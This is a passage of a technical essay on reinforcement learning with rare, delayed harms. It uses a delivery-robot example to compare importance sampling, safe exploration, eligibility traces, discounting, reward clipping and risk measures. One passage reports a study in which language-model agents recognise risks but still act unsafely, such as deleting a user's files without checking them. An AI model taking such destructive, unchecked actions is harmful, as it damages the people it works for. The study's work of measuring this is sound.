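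Long tasks are harder because the weights of successive steps multiply. Suppose a fault could happen at any of 100 steps, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 at each, and the simulator raised every chance to 1 in 10. Only about one run in 38,000 would have no fault, and it would get a weight of about 34,000. An estimate based on a few hundred runs would probably include no such run. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) note that the usual methods for adjusting the sampling do not scale well to long tasks. They instead learn how much to change the probabilities depending on the current state.

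Frank and colleagues' algorithm estimates the value of a fixed policy. *FIRE* (2022) uses the same weights in Q-learning, which also learns which actions to choose. It does this to prepare for failures in edge-computing networks. In *Reconnaissance for Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2021), Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues instead learn about danger separately from reward. They first use a simulator with extra dangerous events to train a "threat function", which estimates how dangerous each action is in each state. They then train an agent to maximise its reward using only actions this function rates as safe.

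The correction requires the real fault rate, which the simulator cannot supply. If the designer enters 1 in 100,000 when the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the robot will confidently overvalue the short route at 1.95. The designer must also include the fault and its penalty in the simulator. Frank and colleagues also assume that the rare event doesn't depend on the agent's current action. The robot's fault does depend on its choice of route, but the designer can meet this assumption by attaching the fault rate to the state of being on rough ground.

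### Expanding from a safe start

Without a good simulator, the agent has to explore the real environment. It can begin in a small area known to be safe and extend that area gradually. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a rover on Mars that must avoid steep ground. Every state has a safety value, which the agent can measure with some error when it visits, and which must never fall below a threshold h. The agent classes a new state s as safe if it knows a safe state s′ for which

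l(s′) − L‖s − s′‖ ≥ h

Here l(s′) is a cautious lower estimate of the safety value at s′, and L is the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance. The test therefore assumes that safety falls as fast as possible between the two states.

In the Mars experiment, the safety limit was a slope of 29 degrees, and L, the most the gradient was assumed to change between neighboring grid cells, was 0.08. If the rover is confident that one cell slopes by no more than 17 degrees, it can class cells up to three away as safe without visiting them. Before it enters a new cell, it also checks that it can reach the cell from the safe area and return. It takes its next measurement at the edge of the safe area, where it is least certain about safety.

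On terrain data from a Mars orbiter, the method never entered an unsafe cell, while an older method did so once. It also explored in 0.8 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.7 for the older method. Murali and colleagues report that the method classed 1,979 states as safe, against 674 for the older one, but they describe a grid of only 1,600 cells, so it is unclear what they counted.

The agent must know L, a safe place to start, and where every action leads. If the value it uses for L is too small, the rover may classify a cell beyond a sudden drop as safe. The method also depends on a measurement that worsens before harm occurs, as slope does. On the short route, 999 trips in 1,000 give the same reward and no sign of danger. The robot would need a reading that rises with the risk, such as vibration in its wheels, and its designer would have to know that vibration matters.

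*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy that is already safe, instead of a safe area. The agent tries a more ambitious policy, but before each action it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the agent switches to the cautious policy. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, so the agent switches early in unfamiliar situations and later as it learns more.

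The agent plans its ambitious policy in a learned model of the environment. An imagined run ends wherever the agent would have to switch to the cautious policy, and the agent receives a low estimate of what that policy would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid situations that force a switch whenever it can earn more by staying within the budget.

Wendl and colleagues tested this on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a simulator. In five repetitions on the real car, the agent stayed within its cost limit throughout learning and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy.

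The guarantee assumes that the environment changes smoothly, that the model's uncertainty covers its errors, and that the cautious policy is safe. It also limits only the average cost, which can allow a rare disaster. A fault that occurs on one trip in 1,000 and has a cost of 5,000 adds only 5 to the average, so a budget of 10 would permit it. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on the probability of reaching particular states to future work.

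The robot's measure of uncertainty would probably fail first. In practice, Wendl and colleagues measure uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree, and this disagreement would shrink with every trip on the short route that passed without incident.

### Dangers known only from description

A person can avoid a danger after reading about it once. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about dangers, so an agent built on one might not need to experience or simulate a fault. An engineer could tell it that the short route causes a fault with a penalty of 5,000 on one trip in 1,000, and it could calculate before its first trip that the route's expected value is −3.

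In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested whether 20 language models show a gap like the one Hertwig and colleagues found between people who read the odds and people who learned by sampling. Each model chose between two gambles, described by either exact probabilities or a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. Models trained for mathematical reasoning mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff and changed their choices only modestly between the two formats, while conversational models changed theirs much more. This suggests that a reasoning model could use a stated fault rate, but the study used only three pairs of gambles and did not ask the models to do anything beyond choosing between them.

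An agent that knows about a danger may still fail to avoid it during a task. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 328 risky situations involving software tools. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and an agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. The models recognised the risk more than 98 percent of the time when the situations were described in general terms, and 78 percent of the time on average when they were shown the detailed record of an agent's actions. When they had to act in the same situations, they behaved safely in at most 26 percent of cases.

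These figures exaggerate the gap. Every situation was risky, so a model that called everything dangerous would have scored 100 percent on the knowledge test. The situations also came from runs in which an agent had already done something unsafe, so they were unusually difficult. Even so, safety instructions raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of safe behaviour from 18 to 55 percent. It rose to 80 percent when a second copy of the model reviewed a general description of each proposed action and criticised the risky ones.

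A similar gap appears in simulated kitchens. In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) placed hazards in the path of agents doing household tasks, such as a phone in the sink where the agent was about to wash a knife. With a written description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92.5 percent of the hazards when asked, but dealt with only 60.1 percent while doing the task. The open model that was best at identifying hazards identified 60.8 percent and dealt with 12.3 percent. Errors in visual perception cannot explain these gaps, because the models received the relevant facts as text.

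*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether written warnings work. It gave nine models 243 household tasks in a text simulator, with an average of 12 possible hazards in each scene. It tested each model with no safety information, with written guidelines that summarised the hazards, with worked examples of safe plans, and with both guidelines and examples. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed without any hazard.

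| Model | No safety information | Written guidelines | Worked examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.8 | 67.5 | 58.0 | 76.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9 | 44.9 | 48.6 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.6 | 16.9 | 30.9 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.9 | 11.9 | 19.8 | 18.9 |

Written guidelines nearly doubled the strongest model's score but hardly helped the two smaller models, which improved more with examples. When Farag and colleagues asked about single actions, Qwen3-32B correctly classed 92.6 percent as safe or unsafe, the best result of any model. Its main problem was applying this knowledge consistently across a long plan. Asking the models to revise their plans after checking them for hazards raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 78.2 percent, but often made models less likely to complete the task.

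The evidence on rare dangers is limited. In none of these experiments was an agent warned of a danger with a small stated probability and then left to run for a long time without the danger occurring. The kitchen hazards were familiar and present in the scene, whereas the robot's fault is invisible until it happens. The models tested are also no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may act on warnings more reliably.

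A description also has to come from someone who knows the danger. A language model may have learned from its training text that rough ground damages wheels, but it can't have learned how often this happens on a particular route.

A Q-learner can lose even a correct warning if it is given only as an initial value estimate. Suppose an engineer sets the short route's initial estimate to its true value of −3. With α = 0.1, 16 trips without a fault raise the estimate above the safe route's value of 1, usually long before the first fault. To keep the warning, the engineer could store it as simulated experience, such as 100,000 trips with 100 faults, and have the robot average its real trips with the simulated ones. Sixteen real trips without a fault would then hardly change the estimate.

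## Tracing late harm back to the action that caused it

Without a warning, the delivery robot will eventually have its first fault on the short route. How quickly a Q-learner then learns to avoid that route depends partly on whether the robot can detect any sign of the fault in the five steps before the penalty.

Suppose a trip with a fault passes through five states, F1 to F5, that never occur on a clean trip, as a wheel vibrates more and more. The robot incurs the 5,000 penalty when it leaves F5. As before, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The estimates have settled at 2 for the short route and 1 for the safe one. The estimates for the fault states are still 0.

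The first fault lowers the estimate for F5 to −500. On the second fault, the robot moves from F4 to F5, which it now rates at −500, so the estimate for F4 falls by 0.1 × 0.99 × 500 = 49.5. Each further fault extends the effect back one more state, where the drop is about ten times smaller. The estimate for the short route first changes on the sixth fault, after about 6,000 trips, and falls by only 0.005.

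The estimates for the fault states keep falling with every fault, because trips without a fault never update them. On the 12th fault, the short route's estimate drops below 1 and the robot switches to the safe route. By then it has lost 60,000.

Even this assumes that the robot has only one action in each fault state. If it had two, Q-learning would use the higher of the two estimates, and F5 would look harmless until the robot had tried both actions there and been penalized for each. A reward spreads back without this extra delay, because one good action is enough to raise the maximum.

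### Looking several steps ahead

The simplest remedy is to wait a few steps before updating. An n-step return adds up the next n rewards and uses an estimate only for what follows:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

With n = 6, the return for the choice of route includes the penalty. The first fault then lowers the short route's estimate by 0.1 × 0.99⁵ × 5,000, or about 475. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), illustrates the same effect with a reward. After an agent wanders through a grid to a goal, one-step learning improves its estimate for only the last move, while 10-step learning improves its estimates for the last ten.

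Eligibility traces achieve something similar without a fixed n. The agent keeps a number, called the trace, for each recent action. The trace starts at 1 and shrinks as the agent multiplies it by γλ at every step, where λ is between 0 and 1. Each temporal-difference error changes all recent estimates in proportion to their traces. With λ = 0.9, the trace of the route choice is still 0.56 when the penalty arrives.

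| Method | Fault that first changes the short route's estimate | Size of that change |
|---|---|---|
| One-step Q-learning | 6th | −0.005 |
| Three-step returns | 2nd | −48 |
| Six-step returns | 1st | −475 |
| Traces, λ = 0.5 | 1st | −15 |
| Traces, λ = 0.9 | 1st | −281 |

A longer return is noisier because it also includes whatever else happens on the way. Suppose each of the five later steps has a random reward with a standard deviation of 10, perhaps because the robot sometimes has to wait for a lift. These rewards don't depend on the route, but they give the six-step return a standard deviation of about 22. With α = 0.1, the estimate for each route then fluctuates by about 5 in either direction, which hides the difference of 1 between the routes on clean trips. A one-step update is less noisy because it replaces the later rewards with an estimate that already averages over many trips.

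Sutton and Barto compared values of n on a 19-state random walk, and intermediate values gave the smallest errors. In four other test problems, an intermediate λ was generally best, and performance fell sharply as λ approached 1. They call eligibility traces the "first line of defense" against long delays. But they recommend one-step methods when a simulator can produce data easily, because the extra computation that traces need is better used to process more data.

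Exploration also complicates learning because Q-learning is meant to estimate the value of the best behaviour, but a six-step return includes the effects of the robot's random actions. One solution, Watkins's Q(λ), sets all earlier traces to zero whenever the agent takes an action that does not look best. If the robot has two actions at each step and ε = 0.1, this happens between the choice of route and the penalty on 23 percent of faulty trips, so those faults do not directly affect the route's estimate.

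Traces also fade. If the penalty came 60 steps after the choice instead of five, a trace with λ = 0.9 would have shrunk to about 0.001, and the first fault would lower the route's estimate by only 0.5. The actions just before the penalty would receive nearly all the blame. *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces* (2025) proposes passing each trace through a series of memory stages, so that a learner can concentrate credit on a particular window in the past. The paper is about the brain, which, like the robot, must learn from results that can come many events after an action.

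*RUDDER* (2018) analysed why, with delayed rewards, one-step estimates stay wrong for a long time and whole returns vary too much. To fix this, it moves a delayed reward to the decisions that make the outcome predictable. For the robot, most of the penalty would move to the first visible sign of the fault, right after the choice of route. *TRACE* (2026) applies a related idea to language-model agents that work over many turns, giving them feedback on each turn as well as on the final result.

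### Replaying stored trips

The robot can also store its trips and learn from them again. If it replays the faulty trip 100 times, its estimate for F1 comes within 3 percent of the true value. Replaying the steps in reverse order changes the estimate at the fork in a single pass, but only by 0.005, because each of the six updates multiplies the effect by 0.1. The robot therefore needs many passes even in reverse order.

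The agent must also replay the trips without faults, or it will conclude that every short trip ends in a fault. Sutton and Barto explain that one-step learning, repeated on a fixed set of experience with a small enough learning rate, converges to the values that would be correct if the observed frequencies were the true ones. If the first fault occurs on trip 1,000, the short route's estimate becomes −2.75, which happens to be right. If it occurs on trip 200, the estimate becomes −21.8.

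Replay therefore removes the delay, as long as the memory still holds the faulty trip, but it adds no evidence about the fault rate. In the variant with one fault in 100,000 trips, a robot that happened to have its fault on trip 1,000 would also estimate the route's value at −2.75, although the true value is 1.95.

### When the fault leaves no sign

All of these calculations depend on the robot being able to see the fault states. Suppose instead that a faulty trip looks exactly like a clean one until the penalty. After either route, the robot crosses the same yard, enters the same building and unloads at the same shelf, so it sees the same five states.

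In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent records eight episodes. In one, it visits state A, moves to state B and earns nothing. The other seven start in B, and six of them earn 1. Averaging the rewards that followed A gives A a value of 0. One-step learning gives A a value of 0.75, because A led to B and six of the eight visits to B earned 1. If B is always the same situation, 0.75 is the better prediction. But if B after A differs from the other Bs in some way the agent cannot see, one-step learning has combined two situations it should have kept separate.

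The robot makes this mistake about the yard. If it takes the short route on a share f of its trips, it receives the penalty on f/1,000 of all trips that cross the yard. One-step learning lowers the yard's estimate accordingly, which lowers the estimates for both routes by about 4.75f. The table shows the averages around which the estimates settle.

| Share of trips on the short route | Short, one-step | Safe, one-step | Short, whole returns | Safe, whole returns |
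|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.76 | 0.76 | −2.75 | 1 |
| 50% | −0.38 | −1.38 | −2.75 | 1 |
| 95% | −2.52 | −3.52 | −2.75 | 1 |

In every row, one-step learning estimates the short route's value as 1 higher than the safe route's, so the robot prefers the short route forever. More faults do not help. A larger penalty does not help either, because it would lower both estimates equally. Replaying the trips one step at a time converges to the same wrong answer.

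Learning from whole returns avoids this because it never uses an estimate for the yard. It estimates each route's value from the returns on trips that used it. But one fault also lowers the estimates for every other choice on the same trip, such as which shelf the robot used. The robot then needs many more trips to learn that the shelf was not the cause.

*Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2011) describes a similar failure, in which Q-learning kept choosing the wrong branch because two hidden states looked alike. Evolutionary methods, which score whole policies by their total reward, did better, but the evolved policy still had to act the same way in both states because it could not tell them apart.

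*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) uses the disagreement between the two ways of learning to test for hidden states. An agent estimates the same values with two settings of λ and compares them. The paper proves that the gap between the two estimates is always zero if the agent's observations contain everything relevant to the future, and almost always above zero in a broad class of environments where they do not. In the last row of the table, the gap is 0.23 for the short route and 4.52 for the safe one. Because the larger gap is on the safe route, it shows that something is hidden, but not where the danger is.

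The test also works only after faults have occurred. Before the first fault, both methods rate the short route at 2 and the safe route at 1, so comparing the methods shows no difference.

Once an agent detects a gap between its two value estimates, it can learn what to remember to close it. Remembering which route it took would be enough for the robot, because it would then have separate estimates for "the yard after the short route" and "the yard after the safe route", and one-step learning would work again. Allen and colleagues trained agents with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, and penalised them for the gap. On a set of difficult tasks with hidden information, these agents often did much better than agents with a single value estimate, and never worse.

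*Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) combined memory with traces in an agent that uses each experience once and then discards it. On five memory tasks, the agent matched a standard method that learns from batches of experience.

### How discounting hides a late cost

A robot that discounts too steeply will still prefer the short route, even if it traces the penalty to the right choice. With the penalty five steps away, the short route is worth 2 − 5γ⁵, which is higher than the safe route's 1 if the discount factor γ is below about 0.72.

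Few designers would choose such a low γ, but a longer delay has the same effect. With γ = 0.9, the robot rejects the short route only if the damage comes within 15 steps. With γ = 0.99 the limit is 160 steps, and with γ = 0.999 it is about 1,600. A robot that makes ten decisions per second reaches 160 steps in 16 seconds, so damage that shows up the next day would have almost no influence on its choices. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) compared discount factors from 0.5 to 0.999 and found that all the discount weights were close to zero by 6,000 steps.

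*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example in which discounting keeps an agent from ever reaching its goal. The agent can reach the goal in five steps that cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, after which there are no further costs. It can also move back and forth forever at a cost of 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted cost is 10 for the endless cycle and 11.4 for the path to the goal, so an agent that minimizes discounted cost never reaches the goal. With a factor of 0.95, the costs are 20 and 13.1, and the agent goes to the goal.

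If a task has a definite end, as each delivery does, the designer can avoid the problem by not discounting. Otherwise, γ has to be high enough to account for the longest delay that matters, and the designer may not know that delay for a hazard nobody has encountered.

### Q-learning and SARSA at the edge of a cliff

So far, the ground has caused the faults. When the agent's own random actions can cause harm, the learning rule affects which route looks better. SARSA is a close relative of Q-learning with the rule

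Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning therefore estimates an action's value if the agent behaves perfectly afterwards, while SARSA estimates its value under the agent's actual behaviour, including exploration.

Sutton and Barto compare Sarsa and Q-learning on a grid with a cliff between the start and the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. Both agents explore with ε = 0.1 and do not discount future rewards.

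Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs along the cliff's edge. An agent that moves in one of four random directions 10 percent of the time has a 2.5 percent chance of stepping off at each square beside the cliff, and a 22 percent chance over ten such squares. SARSA's estimates include these falls, so it learns a longer path away from the edge. After the early episodes, SARSA earns a reward of roughly −25 per episode and Q-learning roughly −50, although Q-learning's path is better for an agent that never acts at random. If both agents gradually stop exploring, they end up on the shortest path.

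The two rules give the same value for the delivery robot's original short route, where the fault rate does not depend on how the robot drives. If faults instead come only from a random wrong turn of the wheels, which the robot makes while exploring on one trip in 1,000, Q-learning values the short route at 2 and SARSA values it at about −2.75. Q-learning's value is correct if the robot will stop exploring after training, and SARSA's is correct if it will continue. Anyone judging a trained agent therefore needs to know whether it was still exploring when its developers measured its performance.

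SARSA learns from a slip only when one happens. A variant, Expected SARSA, averages the estimates for all possible next actions, weighted by the agent's probability of taking each. Once the agent has fallen from a square, every later visit to that square takes the risk of another fall into account, even if the agent doesn't slip. In a comparison that Sutton and Barto reproduce, Expected SARSA earned more than SARSA and Q-learning over the first 100 episodes at every learning rate tested. The agent can calculate the average because it knows how often it explores. It doesn't know how often the rough ground causes a fault, so it can't account for that risk in the same way.

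### Recent results on delayed danger

One of the clearest recent results on delayed danger comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*. They trained a network to warn that a humanoid robot would later fall or be hit. Their safety value for a state is the worst reading that a safety signal ℓ will ever reach from that state on:

V(xₜ) = max of ℓ(xₜ), ℓ(xₜ₊₁), ℓ(xₜ₊₂), …

A positive value means the robot will become unsafe. Because the definition uses a maximum instead of a discounted sum, a fall 100 steps away counts as much as one on the next step. Earlier methods learned this value with one-step updates and a discount, so information about a fall spread back slowly. The new method picks a random number of steps, takes the worst reading over those steps, and only sometimes includes its own estimate of what happens afterwards. The average number of steps is 1/(1 − λ), which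 is 100 at the main setting of λ = 0.99.

The table gives the share of the longest possible warning time that each method achieved before the robot became unsafe.

| Task | One-step method with discounting | New method, λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 22% | 99.98% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 22% | 98% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 23% | 99% |
| Real robot, pushed on flat ground | 62% | 81% |
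| Real robot, balls thrown at it | 14% | 74% |

With λ = 0, which reduces the method to one-step updates, the simulated results fell to between 22 and 26 percent. This suggests that the longer horizon accounts for almost all the improvement. On the real robot, λ = 0.5 did slightly better on flat ground, with 84 percent. Chen and colleagues think noisy sensors make distant events harder to predict and recommend matching the average horizon to the usual time before a failure.

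Warning time alone is a lenient measure, because a network that always warned would score 100 percent. But on flat ground, the new method's estimates were also much more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.09 compared with 1.04.

The experiments studied delayed harm but not rare harm, because Chen and colleagues began every simulated episode by pushing the robot towards danger, which gave the network many failures to learn from. On the short route, 999 trips in 1,000 end safely, so a network trained on the average outcome would rate the fork as safe. It could give a warning at F1, once the fault had begun, but the warning would help only if the robot could still prevent the damage.

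In *Arrive and Survive* (2026), simulated robots received only a single bit indicating failure, yet they learned to take detours around pits and to slow down between them. In all 12 tasks, they survived longer than robots trained with a method that lacked this signal.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) addresses even later feedback. The agent learns only whether a whole run, or the run up to some checkpoint, was acceptable. A network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable. A factor close to 1 means the step added little evidence of a violation, while a factor far below 1 sharply lowers the predicted probability and marks the step as a likely cause. The agent treats the negative logarithm of each factor as the cost of that step.

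The agent kept its average cost below the limit of 25 in all eight tasks of the main comparison, although it knew neither the limit nor the costs. A simpler method with the same information exceeded the limit in five tasks and usually needed more labelled runs. In some tasks, the agent's safety came with lower reward. A simulated walker earned 2,211, compared with 2,682 for an agent that knew the true costs.

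The inferred costs were usually highest near the moment the total cost crossed the limit. This helps when the last few actions caused the violation, but the delivery robot's mistake comes five steps earlier. If the fault is hidden, the network can fit the labels equally well by assigning the cost to the choice of route or to a later step on the same trip.

The required share of acceptable runs also matters. Low and colleagues usually set it to 90 percent, which the short route would easily meet because 99.9 percent of its trips are free of faults. To exclude that route, the designer would have to require about 99.98 percent, the robot's break-even rate, and collect many thousands of labelled trips to distinguish 99.9 percent from 99.98 percent.

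## Deciding how heavily a rare punishment should count

Even a robot that traces a fault to its choice of route will keep taking the short route if the punishment is too small to outweigh 999 good trips. Its designer can make the punishment larger, but this also makes the average reward harder to estimate.

### Why a rare harm needs a large punishment

On a clean trip, the short route yields 1 more than the safe one. A fault with probability p and punishment C lowers the short route's average reward by pC, so the safe route is better only if C is greater than 1/p. The punishment therefore has to exceed 1,000 if a fault occurs once in 1,000 trips, and 100,000 if it occurs once in 100,000.

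Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, worked out how large the punishment for an accident must be when a car learns to overtake. In their model, a drive ends in an accident with probability p and then gets a total reward of −r, while every other drive gets between −1 and 1. If pr is very small, the car may learn to drive recklessly, because the extra successful overtakes outweigh the accidents. A designer who wants at most one accident in a billion drives therefore needs a punishment much larger than a billion.

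The variance of the total reward R is the average of R² minus the square of the average of R. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the first term, and the average of R is at most pr + (1 − p) in size. Therefore

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

When p is small and r is at least 1/p, the right-hand side is close to pr². At r = 1/p the variance is about 1/p, and making the punishment ten times larger makes the variance 100 times larger.

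For the short route, the variance is 0.001 × 0.999 × 5,000², or about 25,000. The standard error of an average over n trips is √(25,000/n), so without a simulator, the robot needs about 25,000 trips for an estimate accurate to within 1. It needs fewer to find out which route is better, because the routes differ by 4. The table shows how this changes with the size of the punishment when the fault rate stays at one in 1,000 trips.

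| Punishment for a fault | Average worth of the short route | Variance | Trips until the standard error equals the gap between the routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 5,000 | −3 | 25,000 | 1,560 |
| 50,000 | −48 | 2.5 million | 1,040 |
| 500,000 | −498 | 250 million | 1,003 |

A larger punishment helps at first, because the gap grows faster than the noise. But the number of trips needed never falls below 1,000, which is 1/p. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that a learner needs about 1/p runs on average to see its first accident, whatever the punishment.

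They also considered subtracting a baseline (an estimate of the usual total reward) from each result before learning from it, which is a standard way to reduce noise. They concluded that this doesn't solve the problem, because the baseline is just as noisy.

### Taking the safety rules out of learning

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead divided the car's policy into two parts. The first part learns from rewards and chooses what they call desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to each nearby car, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. The second part, which does not learn, plans the next second of driving to match the desires as closely as possible under hard rules, such as staying on the road and not coming close to another car's predicted position. The rewards then only need to cover comfort and progress, so they can stay small.

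The team demonstrated this on a double merge, where cars arrive from both sides and many have to cross over. They used proprietary software and did not compare their method with others, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how well the division works. The car's safety also depends on accurate predictions of what other drivers will do.

Like other hard-coded safeguards, these rules work only for dangers the designer already knows about. For the delivery robot, the rule would be "never take the short route", which would also keep it off the variant.

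### What clipping does to a large punishment

Very large rewards can disrupt a neural network, because one huge update changes many estimates at once. A common precaution is clipping, which replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) reports that the deep Q-network that learned to play Atari games clipped both rewards and temporal-difference errors to between −1 and 1. Eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points, but the agent received 1. With its rewards clipped this way, the agent maximises how often it gets rewards instead of their total.

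If the delivery robot's designer clips rewards to between −2 and 2, the ordinary rewards stay the same, but the punishment for a fault shrinks from 5,000 to 2. The short route's average reward rises from −3 to 1.998. The robot would then prefer the short route unless faults happened on more than half of all trips, and more experience would make it more certain of this wrong choice.

With the Atari range of −1 to 1, a clean trip earns 1 on either route, and a fault subtracts 1. The safe route is then better by a thousandth, or by a hundred-thousandth in the variant. The robot would eventually choose the safe route in both cases, but that is the wrong choice in the variant.

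Clipping can also make small punishments count too much. In the game Pitfall, punishments are common and can be as small as 1, while rewards of 2,000 to 5,000 are rare. After clipping, avoiding the punishments mattered so much that learning became nearly impossible. *Go-Explore* (2019) therefore multiplied every reward in that game by 0.001, which kept their relative sizes.

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art, which keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the network's learning targets. It normalises each new target by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If each new target has weight β in these running figures, no normalised target can exceed √((1 − β)/β) in size. With β = 0.0001, the limit is about 100, whether the penalty for the robot's first fault is 5,000 or five million. A larger penalty still raises the running standard deviation, which the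 agent uses to convert the network's output back to real units, so Pop-Art protects the network from extreme targets without changing the agent's goal.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer method that is popular for training language models, also discards the size of a punishment. The model gives G answers to the same prompt. To score each answer, the trainer subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) includes a proof that no score can exceed √(G − 1) in size, which is about 2.65 for a group of eight.

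Suppose the robot learned this way from groups of four short and four safe trips. In a group without a fault, each short trip scores +1 and each safe trip −1. In a group with one fault, the faulty trip scores −2.65 and the other seven score about +0.38 each, regardless of route. Over many groups, a short trip still scores about +0.99 on average, so the robot would keep choosing the short route however many faults it had.

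### Rules that give bad outcomes more weight

A designer can also change what the agent maximises. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes several alternatives to the average return.

Under the worst-case rule, the agent picks the policy whose worst possible outcome is best, however unlikely that outcome is. One version of Q-learning does this by keeping the lowest value it has ever computed for each action:

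Q(s,a) ← min( Q(s,a), r + γ max Q(s′,a′) )

These estimates can fall but never rise, so a single fault would make the robot avoid a route permanently. García and Fernández report that this agent's extreme pessimism did more harm than good in a test on a grid with a cliff.

With a variance penalty, the agent maximises the average reward minus a constant times the variance. This penalises surprisingly good results as much as surprisingly bad ones. García and Fernández add that variance can understate the danger of very rare, severe losses, and that finding the best policy under this rule is computationally intractable in general.

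Another option is to count harm separately from reward, as a cost, and to maximise reward while keeping the expected cost below a budget. In practice, the agent often maximises

reward − λ × (cost − budget)

and raises the price λ whenever its average cost exceeds the budget. A budget of 1 per trip excludes the original short route and permits the variant, which is the right decision in both cases. But as with the race car's budget, a limit on the average can still allow a rare disaster. An owner who could afford to lose 5 on every trip, but not 5,000 at once, needs a different rule.

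Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1 percent. (Some papers label this level 0.01 and others 0.99.) Of 1,000 trips on the original short route, the worst 1 percent are ten trips, typically one with a fault and nine without:

(−4,998 + 9 × 2) / 10 = −498

On the variant, the worst 1 percent of 100,000 trips are 1,000 trips, again with one fault, and their average is −3.

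| What the robot maximises | Safe route | Short, 1 fault in 1,000 | Short, 1 fault in 100,000 | Short, judged from a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | −3 | 1.95 | 2 |
| Average minus 0.01 × variance | 1 | −253 | −0.55 | 2 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 1 | −48 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 1 | −498 | −3 | 2 |
| Worst case | 1 | −4,998 | −4,998 | 2 |

On the original route, every rule leads to the safe choice, even the plain average. On the variant, the stricter rules make the robot give up a route worth 1.95. That may be a mistake for an owner with a large fleet, who can absorb an occasional loss of 5,000, but an owner whom the loss would bankrupt might reasonably accept the lower average.

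The CVaR is the average of the worst outcomes, and s is the share of outcomes it includes. If s is at least the fault rate p, the short route scores 2 − 5,000p/s. Using the worst 1 percent therefore has the same effect here as multiplying the punishment by 100 and maximising the average. In the variant, the robot rejects the short route whenever s is below 5 percent.

The last column is the same for every rule. Until the first fault, the robot has never earned less than 2 on the short route, so it takes that route no matter how risk-averse it is. The risk-averse car that drove through the dangerous belt failed for the same reason.

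### When caution stops an agent from finding the safe route

Aversion to risk can also discourage an agent from exploring enough to find a safe alternative. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a maze with two routes. The short route passes a cell where a guard, invisible to the agent, is sometimes present. This route costs 2 without the guard and 20 with it, while the long route always costs 4. The limit is an average cost of 5 over the worst 5 percent of episodes, so only the long route is acceptable. Over all episodes, however, the short route's average cost is below 5. It is 4.7 if the guard is there 15 percent of the time and 3.8 if the guard is there 10 percent of the time.

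An agent that considered only the average cost always chose the short route. An existing risk-averse method found the long route in 60 percent of runs when the guard appeared more often and in 30 percent when it appeared less often. In the other runs it could get stuck and take neither route, probably because it overestimated the cost of the long one.

McCarthy and colleagues kept the risk-averse goal but used a separate policy to explore. Where the agent's estimates are uncertain, this policy assumes a high reward and a low cost, which leads the agent to explore there. The agent found the long route in 100 percent of runs in one setting and 80 percent in another. However, each setting had only ten runs, and the experimenters had added a small reward in one corner to draw agents towards the long route.

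The results were less clear in a harder task, where a simulated robot had to press the right button among obstacles with a cost limit of 10. Over the worst half of episodes, the new method's cost averaged 9.6 and the older one's averaged 11.9. When both methods trained on the worst quarter instead, both exceeded the limit, the new one by slightly more (12.7 against 11.4).

McCarthy and colleagues aim for a safe policy after exploration but do not guarantee safety during it. Their agents learned about the guard by running into it. The guard appeared 10 percent of the time, 100 times as often as the robot's fault.

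### Extrapolating from moderate losses

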